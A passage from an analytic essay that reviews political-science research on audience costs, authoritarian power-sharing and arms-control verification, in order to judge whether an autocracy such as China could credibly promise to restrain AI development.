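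The second attempt to remove Khrushchev came in October 1964. Its planners waited until they were sure of majorities in the Presidium and the Central Committee, the support of regional party officials and the cooperation of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to uncover the plan. His colleagues called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea and told him to resign, and the Central Committee approved his retirement on 14 October. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts, because their careers had depended on the party rather than on him.

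It is less clear that Khrushchev's colleagues removed him to punish a broken threat. In 1962 he secretly placed missiles in Cuba and then withdrew them under American pressure, and some of his colleagues held this against him. But they also complained about his farm policy, his constant reorganizations of the party and his habit of ignoring their advice, and he stayed in office for almost two years after the retreat. The case is strong evidence that senior officials in a single-party regime can remove a leader, but much weaker evidence about what they will remove him for.

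### Do other states believe autocrats' threats?

Weeks tested the argument on 1,582 disputes that began between 1946 and 1999. They came from the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which record occasions when one state threatened or used force against another. Like Schultz before her, she looked at whether the target responded with military action, since a target that believes a threat should be less willing to do so. She classified the states that started the disputes mainly by Geddes's regime types, and counted any hybrid with a personalist element as personalist.

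When Weeks grouped all nondemocracies together, targets resisted democracies less, as earlier researchers had found. Most of that difference disappeared once she separated the nondemocracies by type. The table shows the predicted rates of resistance, controlling for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Regime making the threat | Predicted chance that the target responds with force |
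|---|---|
| Democracy | .27 |
| Single-party regime | .27 |
| Military regime | .37 |
| New democracy | .44 |
| Personalist regime | .48 |

Targets were about 1.8 times as likely to resist a personalist regime as a democracy, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The estimate for military regimes is too imprecise to show whether they do worse than democracies. The overall pattern held when Weeks left out countries with many disputes, such as China and the Soviet Union. The single-party result therefore doesn't depend on China, which also makes it weak evidence about China in particular.

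Weeks's leftover category of mixed nondemocracies, which included post-Soviet republics, Iran after the Shah and South Africa under apartheid, fits the theory less neatly. Its predicted rate was also about .27, but she had no direct evidence that elites in these countries could act against their leaders. She assumed they could because she saw no reason to think otherwise.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser raised the more basic objection that many of the disputes in such data involve no coercive threat. For example, the data can include a state's seizure of a foreign fishing boat even if that state made no demands.

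They also objected to using a military response as the measure of a threat's failure. By that measure, a threat looks like a success if the target ignores the demand but keeps its troops in their barracks, and like a failure if the target mobilizes its army and then gives in.

Downes and Sechser used a dataset of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that another state change its behaviour and warns of force if it refuses. The dataset records whether the target complied, which is much closer to what the theory is about. Threats from democracies worked no more often than threats from other states.

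Downes and Sechser's result supports Weeks's main claim that democracies have no general advantage, but the two results may have different explanations. Weeks thinks that most autocrats face serious audience costs, as democratic leaders do. Downes and Sechser would have found the same result if audience costs hardly mattered anywhere. Weeks's finding that personalist regimes do worse is less certain, because it relies on the measure they criticized.

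### Estimating the penalty country by country

Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco try to measure the penalty in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*. They estimate a separate audience cost for each country instead of assuming that it follows from the type of regime. In their model, two countries choose each month between peace, a threat and an attack. A country incurs its audience cost when it de-escalates while its opponent stands firm. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco find the audience costs that best fit the behavior of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. The units have no meaning outside the model, so the estimates are useful only for comparing countries.

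Democracies had higher audience costs than autocracies on average, but these costs varied a lot within each group. Some of that variation depended on rivals and on the rules for removing the leader.

| Group of countries | Examples | Average audience cost |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies and partly democratic states with no rival and a directly elected leader | France, Brazil | 17 |
| Democracies and partly democratic states with a rival | United States, India | 14 |
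| Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader | China, Vietnam | 12 |
| Autocracies without such provisions | Saudi Arabia, Swaziland | 8 |

The American group is at 14 and the Chinese group at 12. That gap is much smaller than the usual contrast between democracy and dictatorship would lead one to expect. Part of the reason is that the United States has rivals, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more leeway when those leaders confront a rival. Among individual countries, China ranks near the middle, below the United States.

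The estimates also support Weeks's distinction between types of autocracy. Personalist leaders had lower audience costs than democratic leaders. Civilian regimes whose elites could restrain the leader had higher estimated audience costs than democracies, though the difference could be due to chance.

The figure for China's group may not apply to China itself. The data end five years before Xi took office, and whether China still fits the single-party type is disputed. The grouping also depends on whether a country's constitution provides for removing the executive. China's does for the presidency, but not for the party posts that matter more.

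### How much carries over to promises of restraint

All the evidence so far concerns threats and confrontations. Only part of it applies to a promise not to build or use something.

The power to remove a leader carries over most readily from crises to treaties, since officials who can dismiss him over a failed bluff can also dismiss him over a broken treaty. But they may find it harder to coordinate. When a leader backs down in public, every official knows it and knows that the others know it too. When he breaks a treaty in secret, an official who hears about the forbidden programme cannot easily ask who else has heard, and the leader can make coordination even harder by telling very few people.

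In the earlier invented example, officials in the party-state under inspection had a 0.9 chance of learning about a breach and punishing it. If secrecy cut that chance to 0.6, the expected penalties would fall from 11.2 to 8.8, less than the 10 the leader would gain from the breach, and he would break his promise.

Elite disapproval carries over much less well to secret breaches. A failed bluff damages the country's reputation at once and makes the leader look incompetent, whereas a secret breach damages the country's reputation only if someone discovers it. Until then, the officials who know about it may think the leader has been clever, and they share in whatever the country gains. Weeks's argument that any sensible elite would object to a bluff therefore doesn't show that it would object to successful cheating.

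Her later work gives more weight to what elites want. Her 2012 article *Strongmen and Straw Men* and 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace* sort dictatorships by whether elites can restrain the leader and whether those elites are civilians or soldiers.

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Elites can restrain the leader | Machine | Junta |
| Elites cannot restrain the leader | Boss | Strongman |

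Weeks found that machines, civilian regimes whose leaders answer to other elites, were no more likely than democracies to start conflicts. Juntas, whose leaders also answer to colleagues, were more likely to do so because military officers are readier than civilian officials to see force as a solution. If elites judge leaders by their own preferences, a politburo that valued advanced AI for growth or military power might punish its leader for keeping a promise to limit AI.

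Audience costs can also push against restraint. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco raised one country's audience costs in their model, that country became more likely to start disputes in 81 percent of cases. Its leader could expect the other side to give way, because both knew how much a retreat would hurt him. In most cases the overall effect was nonetheless more peace, because other countries became more cautious. But the audience costs in the model are penalties for backing down, and an elite that despises weakness may see a promise of restraint as weakness too.

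A promise of restraint is therefore not believable just because foreign governments can see that senior officials could remove the leader. Those governments also need some reason to think that the officials want the promise kept and would find out if the leader broke it.

### Evidence from treaties and cooperation

*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) examines which governments sign international agreements and which then comply with them. Most kinds of autocracy differed little from democracies on either count. The exception was the boss, a personalist leader who rules through a party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them.

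One would expect this if nobody at home can punish a boss, since he then risks little by signing. His partners seemed to adapt, as governments of every type were more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it afterwards. A government that expects the other side to cheat has less reason to comply itself, so a boss's poor credibility can weaken his partners' promises as well as his own.

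Chyzh's result is the most relevant to Chinese promises, and it depends on a distinction that outsiders may find hard to draw. Machines and bosses both have a ruling party with a central committee, congresses and local branches, but the party can act against its leader only in a machine. The existence of the Chinese Communist Party therefore doesn't show which one China resembles.

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez, in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), extend the comparison of autocracies to everyday cooperation between governments. They argue that single-party regimes share, in weaker form, some features that make democracies good partners. Their leaders answer to others, their policies are harder to reverse, and outsiders can learn more about them. Mattes and Rodríguez find that single-party regimes cooperate more readily than personalist ones. This supports Weeks,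 but readiness to cooperate is an imperfect guide to reliability, because many friendly acts require very little sacrifice from a government.

A treaty can also matter more to an autocrat than to a democratic leader. Governments that sign a bilateral investment treaty promise to restrain how much they take from foreign investors. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff 2018) finds that these treaties improve the investment climate more in autocracies than in democracies, and do more to help autocratic leaders stay in office. A leader who benefits this way has a reason to keep the promise even if his colleagues don't care about it. But these treaties usually let investors take a government to international arbitration, so much of their credibility may come from abroad. An agreement on AI would need some substitute for arbitration.

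A commitment's credibility may also depend on who the partner is. *Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) argues that institutions that help a ruling party's leaders trust one another also help two party regimes trust each other. Because a dictator in such a regime needs his colleagues' support, policy changes slowly and an agreement is more likely to outlast the leader who signed it. Pairs of states in which both had strong parties were 44 percent less likely to enter a militarized dispute than pairs in which only one did. For strong legislatures, the figure was 54 percent.

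Pairs of a democracy and a strong-party regime were 61 percent more likely to enter a dispute than other mixed pairs. This resembles Leeds's finding about cooperation between democracies and autocracies. Governments of different types may also have more to quarrel about, so neither result shows that one side's promises are weak.

Perry opens with the border settlement that China and Russia completed in 2005, after a centuries-long dispute. It is an awkward example for a theory about ruling parties, because many scholars class Vladimir Putin's Russia as personalist. The two governments also had a strong shared interest in a quiet border while each faced rivals elsewhere.

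### When rivals make peace

Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that even where elites can punish their leader, accountability to them may not substitute for elections when two rivals try to make peace.

The argument starts from a familiar puzzle about why hawks in democracies often find it easier than doves to make peace with an enemy. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leader does, so when a dove proposes a deal, they can't tell whether the time is right or whether he would want a deal at any time. They can infer that a hawk would propose one only if it were worth having. Mao Zedong seems to have understood this, since he told Richard Nixon that he preferred dealing with rightists, who could do what the left only talked about.

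Senior officials in a dictatorship are usually well informed about foreign affairs, and the leader often depends on them for information. They don't need to guess his reasons from his reputation, so being a hawk doesn't make him more persuasive to them. Goldfien concludes that doves are the more likely peacemakers in autocracies, because they want a deal more than hawks do and don't have to persuade voters to accept it.

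He tests this on two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin were elected hawks whose reputations helped them win support at home. Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat were doves who could make bold offers without facing voters. Gorbachev answered to a powerful party elite while Sadat ruled personally, yet both had room to act. This similarity suggests that answering to an elite did not constrain Gorbachev the way elections constrained leaders in the United States and Israel.

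Both cases were famous successes that ended in peace, so they can show how a dovish autocrat reaches an agreement, but not how often such leaders succeed or how long the agreement lasts. Goldfien also leaves open the possibility that elites help enforce an agreement after the leader has made it.

His argument still matters when judging an autocrat's offer. When an American hawk persuades a sceptical public to accept an arms agreement, the other side learns that the agreement has support beyond the president. A dovish autocrat who offers the same agreement may reveal little beyond his own wishes. Even if he is sincere, his offer may still depend on his staying in power or on his successors having their own reasons to honour it.

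Egypt's peace treaty with Israel shows that an autocrat's commitments sometimes outlast him. Soldiers opposed to Sadat assassinated him in 1981, but his successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the peace for three decades. Egypt had recovered the Sinai under the treaty, international observers monitored the forces stationed there, and the United States gave the Egyptian army more than a billion dollars in aid a year for most of that time.

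## Whether parties and legislatures can bind a dictator: the case for and the case against

Most research on credible promises in dictatorships concerns the bargain between a ruler and the generals, ministers and party bosses who keep him in office. He promises them a share of the money, jobs and influence, but no court can hold him to it. Some political scientists think ruling parties and legislatures make his promise believable. Others think these bodies constrain a ruler only while he is too weak to ignore them. The dispute matters for treaties too, because allies who cannot protect their own share of power are unlikely to protect a promise to foreigners.

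### Why allies distrust a dictator's promises

In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) uses a simple game to explain the problem. An official first decides whether to stay loyal or build a secret following, perhaps among army officers. The dictator then decides whether to give the official a share of money or influence, and finally the official decides whether to rebel.

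A loyal official has no means of hurting the dictator, so the dictator has no reason to give him anything. An official with a following can hurt the dictator, but a bribe won't stop him because he keeps the money whether or not he rebels.

Suppose ruling the country is worth 100. An official can spend 5 to build a following, which gives him either control of offices and taxes worth 20 or, if he rebels, a 40 percent chance of winning. Rebelling costs another 10. Rebellion is worth 40 − 10 − 5 = 25 to him, keeping his following without rebelling is worth 15, and staying loyal without building a following is worth nothing, so he rebels. Both men would do better if the official stayed loyal and the dictator paid him 30, because the dictator would keep 70 for certain instead of a 60 percent chance of 100. But once the official has given up his chance to build a following, the dictator would rather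 keep the 30 as well.

Magaloni's solution is a party that controls who gets which job. A loyal official can then expect a series of promotions, and in this example he stays loyal if he thinks the whole career is worth more than 25. For this to work, the dictator has to hand over much of his power to appoint people, and officials have to expect the party to last long enough to reward them. The dictator can still purge a few officials who become too powerful, but if he purges many, the rest stop expecting a reward and start to plot.

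Magaloni argues that multiparty elections further strengthen the ruling party's bargaining position with the dictator, even when the party always wins. A disappointed faction can leave and run against him, which is easier and safer than a coup, so he has to offer his party more to keep it together. Officials in a single-party regime such as China don't have that option.

### How a council or legislature can expose cheating

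A council or legislature could also help by showing the ruler's allies what he is doing. He usually knows far more than they do about how much money there is to share. If he pays them nothing and blames a bad year, they can't tell whether he is lying. They can punish him only by rebelling, which may fail or may bring down a ruler who was telling the truth. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model what changes when the ruler and his allies set up a body that meets regularly and reviews the government's income and spending.

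These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows their model. In three years out of five the government has 100 to share, and the ruler has promised 40 of it to his allies. In the other years it has nothing. The ruler values each year at 75 percent of the year before. In a good year he can break his promise and keep the whole 100, which gains him 40. His allies may then join a challenger and overthrow him. The table shows what he can expect to lose.

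| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected loss without a council | Expected loss with a council | Result when cheating gains him 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 44 | 86 | Keeps his promise either way |
| 50 percent | 34 | 54 | Keeps it only with a council |
| 10 percent | 10 | 11 | Breaks it either way |

With a council, the ruler keeps an average of 36 a year, so his future in office is worth 108 to him. Without one, allies cannot tell a bad year from a theft and may overthrow him in any bad year, so his future in office is worth only about 68 if revolts succeed half the time. The council makes honest rule safer, so an honest ruler has more to lose by stealing. With these numbers, the threat of revolt deters him from stealing if revolts have at least a 37 percent chance of success, compared with 67 percent without the council.

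In the bottom row, the council still meets and the allies still see everything, but they can't do much about it, and the ruler knows this. Boix and Svolik therefore argue that a council helps only when the allies are already fairly strong, and that it cannot replace their strength.

Mexico is the favourable case in both accounts. In the first four decades after independence in 1821, the country had more than 50 presidents. In 1929 Plutarco Elías Calles founded what became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), when no commander was strong enough to seize power alone. About a quarter of the army rebelled in response, but that was the last military revolt in Mexican politics. Magaloni stresses that Calles ruled out re-election, including his own. Presidents served one six-year term, so ambitious rivals could wait for their turn instead of plotting. The party ruled for about 70 years.

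### What happens to rulers and regimes

Boix and Svolik tested their argument on the world's dictatorships from 1950 to 1999. Leaders with an elected legislature lasted 8.47 years on average, and those without one lasted 6.06 years. After they accounted for differences such as income and economic growth, Boix and Svolik found that leaders with a legislature faced about one-eighth the risk of a coup.

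Magaloni compared how long whole regimes lasted between 1950 and 2000. Half of the military regimes collapsed within 5 years, and fewer than a tenth lasted beyond 10. Ninety-five percent of single-party regimes survived 10 years, as did about 75 percent of regimes whose ruling party allowed some competition.

Survival is an indirect measure of whether a ruler keeps his promises, though. He may last because his allies are content with what he gives them, or because he has become so strong that they no longer dare to challenge him. In Magaloni's figures, regimes with multiparty elections collapsed sooner, so if such elections constrain a ruler more, the regimes with more constraint lasted less time.

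Jennifer Gandhi's book *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008) treats legislatures mainly as a way to co-opt groups outside the ruling circle. After King Hussein of Jordan offered the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over schools and religious policy, it stopped denouncing the government in the streets and made its demands in parliament instead. Magaloni objects that a legislative seat gives its holder little power. Once a rival has accepted a seat, the ruler can ignore his demands or take the seat away unless the rival can still threaten a riot or a rebellion, in which case the seat would add little to the threat he already had.

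Gandhi found that dictatorships with legislatures and parties had faster economic growth, but did not find that their leaders lasted longer. Magaloni thinks that counting individual leaders hides the stability of regimes such as Mexico's, which replaced its president every six years. That cannot fully explain Gandhi's result, since Boix and Svolik also counted individual leaders and found a difference in how long they lasted.

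### What happens to investors

Investment offers a more direct test, because people who build a factory are relying on the government not to seize it. In *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008), Joseph Wright compared legislatures in different kinds of dictatorship. Legislatures were associated with higher investment and growth in single-party regimes, but with lower growth in personalist ones. This fits the view that a legislature helps only where somebody other than the ruler has power. It also means a foreign government can learn very little just from knowing that a dictatorship has a legislature.

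Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, look at ruling parties instead. In their model, party officials find out when the ruler robs one of them, whereas outsiders know only what happens to themselves. The officials can therefore resist together, which makes it safer for them to invest.

The protection has limits even in the model. Suppose officials can resist only if the ruler robs more than a tenth of all investors, and a fight would leave him with 40 percent of what he seized. The largest party he would leave mostly alone then contains a quarter of all investors (0.1 ÷ 0.4), because robbing every member and fighting would bring him no more than robbing a tenth of all investors without a fight. But he does rob that tenth, which is two in every five party members, so the party limits how many members he robs without guaranteeing the safety of any one of them.

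Gehlbach and Keefer's main example is China after Mao Zedong's death in 1976. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao had used the Red Guards, a movement outside the party's hierarchy, to attack officials he distrusted. His successor Deng Xiaoping introduced regular rules for evaluating and promoting officials. Colleagues took part in the evaluations, so officials could see how their superiors treated others. The state news agency also began sending its confidential reports to more officials. Local officials then reinvested the profits of the township companies they controlled, even though no law protected those profits from the central government. Average incomes grew by less than 2.5 percent a year between 1952 and 1980, and that rate tripled in the years that followed. China also opened its economy to markets and foreign trade in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the growth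 came from the party's new rules.

Gehlbach and Keefer also compared 107 periods of undemocratic rule in 86 countries, using the ruling party's age as a rough measure of how well established its rules were. Private investment was typically 12.5 percent of national income, and it was nearly one percentage point higher where the ruling party was ten years older. The leader's years in office made no clear difference. Older parties might govern calmer countries, or high investment might keep parties in power. The link was at least as strong when they used the party's age at the start of each period, which makes the second explanation less likely.

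The effect on foreign investment was less than a third as large and could be due to chance. This fits the model, in which a ruling party protects its own members. Foreign investors benefit only indirectly, for instance if the party rewards local officials for attracting them.

Nathan Jensen, Edmund Malesky and Stephen Weymouth found in 2014 that stronger authoritarian legislatures were associated with better legal protection for shareholders against company insiders, but not with a lower risk that the government would seize an investment. Legislators may be able to agree on rules for one another's companies, but preventing the ruler from taking a company is much harder, and closer to what a treaty partner would need from them.

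### How a ruler outgrows his allies

The case against starts from the bottom row of the table, where the allies see everything but can do nothing. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) explains how a ruler gets there. A dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, for example by giving a friend command of a regiment near the capital. His allies may threaten a coup to deter him. But coups are dangerous, and the allies often can't tell whether an appointment is part of a power grab, so they let some of these moves pass, and each one that succeeds makes the next one safer for him.

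Suppose a ruler has to survive four such contests before nobody can remove him, and his chances of surviving them are 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent in turn. He has only a 30 percent chance of surviving all four, but if he wins the first two, his chance of surviving the rest is 72 percent. Most rulers in this example lose power early, while a lucky or skilful minority rule for life. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and established once they can't.

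Boix and Svolik's model shows how even a modest gain in the ruler's own power can make him much harder to overthrow. Suppose a government needs the support of people who hold 60 percent of the power. A ruler who controls 10 percent himself needs allies with another 50. The people outside his coalition hold the remaining 40, so a challenger who has their support still needs 20 from the ruler's allies, or 40 percent of the allies' power. If the ruler's own share rises to 35 percent, he needs allies with only 25, and the challenger must win over 80 percent of their power to get the same 20.

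In the model, an ally joins a revolt only if he expects the challenger to give him more than

ρ × (b + r)

where ρ is the proportion of allies that the revolt needs, b is what the ruler pays him now, and r is the punishment for joining a revolt that fails. If b is 6 and r is 4, the challenger has to offer more than 4 in the first case and more than 8 in the second. The ruler has made revolt harder without paying his allies more or threatening them with anything worse.

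The penalty at home, D in the earlier condition, can therefore shrink while a treaty is in force. A promise may be credible when a contested ruler signs it but no longer be backed by that penalty ten years later, even if the same man is in office and the constitution is unchanged. Between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions, according to figures from Svolik cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016). The written rules are therefore a poor guide to who can remove whom. The publisher's description of Svolik (2012), a book on dictatorships, gives contemporary China as an example of regular and institutionalized leadership change, but China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018.

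### Institutions that follow power

Thomas Pepinsky makes a broader objection in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2014). Rulers and their allies create and design parties and legislatures to suit their own interests and the balance of power at the time. If that balance also determines whether the ruler behaves well, researchers who compare dictatorships with and without legislatures may wrongly credit the legislature for the ruler's behavior.

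Some of the evidence for legislatures is open to this objection. Boix and Svolik found that rulers who seized power in a coup or civil war tended to close their legislatures. Countries that have had one coup are often prone to another, so these rulers would probably have faced more coups anyway, and that history may explain part of the eightfold difference. The bias could also run in the other direction. A ruler who depends heavily on his allies has more reason to create a legislature and is also easier to overthrow, so if legislatures had no effect, countries with them would have more coups.

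There is good evidence that rulers create legislatures when they need allies. A dictator whose economy exports a single product can live off that product and needs fewer allies. Boix and Svolik estimate that such a ruler, if he has no legislature, has about a 1 in 28 chance of creating one in any given year, compared with about 1 in 8 in a highly diversified economy. However, they found no clear effect for oil exports, where one would expect the pattern to be strongest.

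The Soviet Politburo is the clearest case of an institution whose workings changed with the balance of power, even though its formal rules hardly changed between the 1920s and Stalin's death in 1953. Until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members generally followed those rules and made the main decisions together. Afterwards, Stalin decided matters with four to eight men he chose, often late at night and with no record of what they agreed. When his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his colleagues began to meet without him. They held 39 formal meetings in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952, with set agendas and committees. A foreign diplomat could not have detected these changes from the Politburo's rules alone.

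Institutions can still matter if Pepinsky is right, because an institution that reflects the balance of power can also affect what people do. In the middle row of the table, for example, the council alone determines whether the ruler keeps his promise. A ruler may also need years to remove a party's rules, which gives his allies a chance to notice and resist. But an outsider who wants to know whether an institution will restrain a ruler has to look at who controls the police, the army and appointments.

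### Sharing money and sharing power

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, offer a way to tell which arrangements bind a ruler. They reserve the term power sharing for deals in which the ruler gives his partners both some of the benefits of office and the means to hurt him if he takes those benefits back. Much of the earlier research looked mainly at the benefits. In Saudi Arabia, for example, citizens receive well-paid government jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no power over the king.

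A ruler can transfer real power by letting a legislature or party decide some matters, as the English Crown did after 1688, so that taking those decisions back would require effort. But in most dictatorships, the ruler can easily reverse such a concession by packing a legislature or court with followers, or by dismissing party leaders who oppose him. This creates what Meng and colleagues call a Catch-22. A ruler with weak institutions could make himself more believable by promising to respect them, but because the institutions are weak, the promise isn't believable.

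Meng and colleagues describe a model by Robert Powell, whose work on shifting power between states appeared earlier, in which this problem stops a deal from being made at all. Suppose a rebel commander could gain 20 by fighting on, and the ruler offers him a permanent share of the budget worth 30. If there is a chance s that the ruler will later undermine the deal and leave him with nothing, he accepts only if

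(1 − s) × 30 ≥ 20

so s can be no higher than one third. Above that, both sides fight over something they could have divided. After the change of regime in Sudan in 2019, the army promised elections within 39 months, but no institution was strong enough to hold it to that.

Ruling parties vary widely in how well they escape the Catch-22, and many do not outlive their founder. A party that a president creates in office is usually his personal tool, whereas the leaders and members of a party that existed before the regime are more likely to have their own base of support. The Chinese Communist Party was founded in 1921, 28 years before it took power, which counts in its favour. But Stalin came to dominate the Bolshevik party even though it was also older than the Soviet state.

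Where institutions are weak, a ruler can share power by letting others control armed men. A separate minister of defence, for instance, deals directly with the commanders and could threaten a coup if the ruler tried to push him aside. But the minister could also stage a coup even if the ruler left him in place. Parties and legislatures carry a milder version of this risk, since the meetings that let officials coordinate against a broken promise also let them organise to remove a ruler who has kept his word.

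A strong institution may also grow in ways its creator didn't intend, because each concession gives its members more leverage to demand others. This helps explain why autocrats so seldom bind themselves, which Hyde and Saunders found puzzling. Some rulers refuse to share power even when sharing would guarantee their survival, because they would rather take everything for some years and risk being overthrown.

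On this account, to judge whether a body restrains a dictator, a foreign government should ask what he would lose by ignoring it. The body can help restrain him by letting his allies see what he does and act together, but however often it meets, it adds very little unless those allies could remove him or seriously damage his rule.

### From insiders to a rival state

Almost all of this research concerns promises to people inside the country, such as party officials, generals and local investors. They usually find out fairly soon when the ruler cheats them, and they are the ones who can punish him. A foreign rival is in a much weaker position because it has no members on the council, and the ruler's allies may gain from cheating it.

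Suppose the ruler in the earlier example signs an arms agreement and then breaks it, gaining 40 for the government. If he gives his allies the share he promised them, they have no reason to revolt, and the council helps them check that he has done so. A well-run party could therefore make it easier for a government to cheat foreigners, because its members can trust one another to share the gains. They would object only if they expected to lose more than they gained from the breach, perhaps because it led to sanctions or an arms race.

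Investment treaties come closest to a promise made to outsiders. Arias and colleagues argue that a ruler who cannot build strong institutions at home can borrow them from abroad, in this case the international tribunals that hear investors' claims. If a ruler seizes a mine worth 100 and has a 60 percent chance of having to pay full compensation, his expected gain falls from 100 to 40.

Arias and colleagues followed 921 leaders in 132 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1960 and 2013. In the most autocratic countries, a leader who had signed one such treaty was 87 percent less likely to lose office in a given period than one who had signed none. In fairly democratic countries, the treaty made no clear difference. The figure is probably so large partly because of the kind of leader who signs, although the pattern held when they matched similar leaders and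 used other methods to account for this. Bond prices support the idea that the treaties reassured investors, since autocratic governments' bonds rose in price in the days after they signed a treaty, while democracies' bonds did not.

In their model, though, a greedy ruler seizes property with or without the treaty. The treaty raises the chance that a tribunal will reverse the seizure, which is enough to attract investors. A promise about weapons or AI offers no such remedy. If a government secretly trained a forbidden AI system and gained a military lead, no tribunal could give its rivals back the time they had lost.

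The two kinds of promise also affect the ruler's allies differently. Foreign investment brings them money directly, since foreign firms often take local partners with good political connections. Arias and colleagues mention firms that felt they had to do business with relatives of senior Chinese officials. So the allies have their own reasons to want an investment treaty kept. But an agreement to limit AI would require many of them, including the heads of AI companies and the officers who want the technology, to give something up.

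A breach is also harder for a rival state to detect than for an investor, and the arrangements that keep party officials informed do not help the rival. Gehlbach and Keefer describe news reports that helped Chinese officials trust their leaders, but those reports were confidential.

Outsiders do have one way to punish a ruler, which is to leave. Meng and colleagues cite research by Yuhua Wang that found the law is better enforced in Chinese regions where foreign investors dominate, because those investors can move their money elsewhere. A rival state could similarly start building what it had agreed not to build. That threat doesn't depend on anyone inside the other country, but it deters cheating only if the rival would discover the cheating in time to catch up.

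## The case that interests and verification matter more than the type of regime

Some scholars argue that a state, whatever its type of regime, keeps an arms limit as long as the limit serves its interests and its partners would catch a breach in time to respond. They therefore doubt that a foreign government needs to study a ruler's colleagues or a parliament's powers. If they are right, a government that wants a promise of AI restraint from China should worry more about what inspectors could see than about who could remove Xi Jinping.

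### How leaders judge one another

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press finds that leaders facing a possible war judge an opponent's credibility by what he has at stake now and whether he is strong enough to act, rather than by whether he kept his word in the past.

For his doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press used American and British archives on the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and backed down, but American and British officials found its threats increasingly credible. They did not judge the Soviet Union by its record, even though they worried constantly about their own reputation.

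Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, describes a similar pattern in the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Britain and France were democracies throughout, so their type of government cannot explain why Germany stopped believing them.

This argument applies only partly to promises of restraint. Interests still matter, because a state that fears an AI accident or expects to lose a race has its own reasons to keep a limit. But strength, which makes a threat more believable, makes a promise not to build something less believable, because a state with many chips and skilled engineers is better able to break it. The commitment problem also makes China's interests today a poor guide to how it will behave later.

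### Penalties at home in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases where the theory should have worked best, such as those in which a democratic leader issued a clear ultimatum.

The clearest case was the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave it 12 hours to pull its troops back from the canal and let theirs in. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. In a poll taken after the ceasefire, 53 percent of British respondents agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation, even though the retreat should have badly damaged him politically. Most of his critics had opposed the use of force from the start. He resigned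 the following January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

American voters punished Jimmy Carter over the hostages Iran seized in 1979, but they had begun to demand tougher action before he threatened any. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. He worried about failing to act on his own public warning, but the public had wanted a harder line on Cuba before he gave it. There is also little sign that the Soviets understood his position at home. One of Khrushchev's aides later recalled that nobody in Moscow had realized that publicizing a proposed missile trade would make things harder for the White House.

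Snyder and Borghard conclude that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader is consistent. They also respond to the objection that the largest penalties for backing down never appear in the historical record. Leaders do sometimes abandon threats, they answer, and historians can see what happens next.

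Together with Downes and Sechser's finding that democracies' threats work no better than other states' threats, this seriously challenges the idea that democracies are more believable because their leaders speak in public. Domestic politics could still matter, since voters or party officials who wanted a limit on AI could punish a leader who broke it. The type of regime would then matter because it determines whose wishes count. Snyder and Borghard also studied only threats and took no position on promises.

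### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

If penalties at home are unreliable, foreign governments have to rely on catching a breach themselves. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom arrange this because inspectors would also learn other things, such as how to attack a base they are checking for banned weapons. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

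An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. In the model, a state will not cheat in secret if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W − V is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ is how much the state values the next period compared with this one.

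Suppose each period is a month, S is 20, W − V is 100, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If a month of secret work has a 10 percent chance of success, the other side needs a 39 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 94 percent. A technology that can advance suddenly therefore needs much closer inspection.

The table also accounts for the danger to the inspected state. The numbers are invented and simplify the model. A positive number means the inspecting state would gain from an attack, which could include sabotage or support for a coup.

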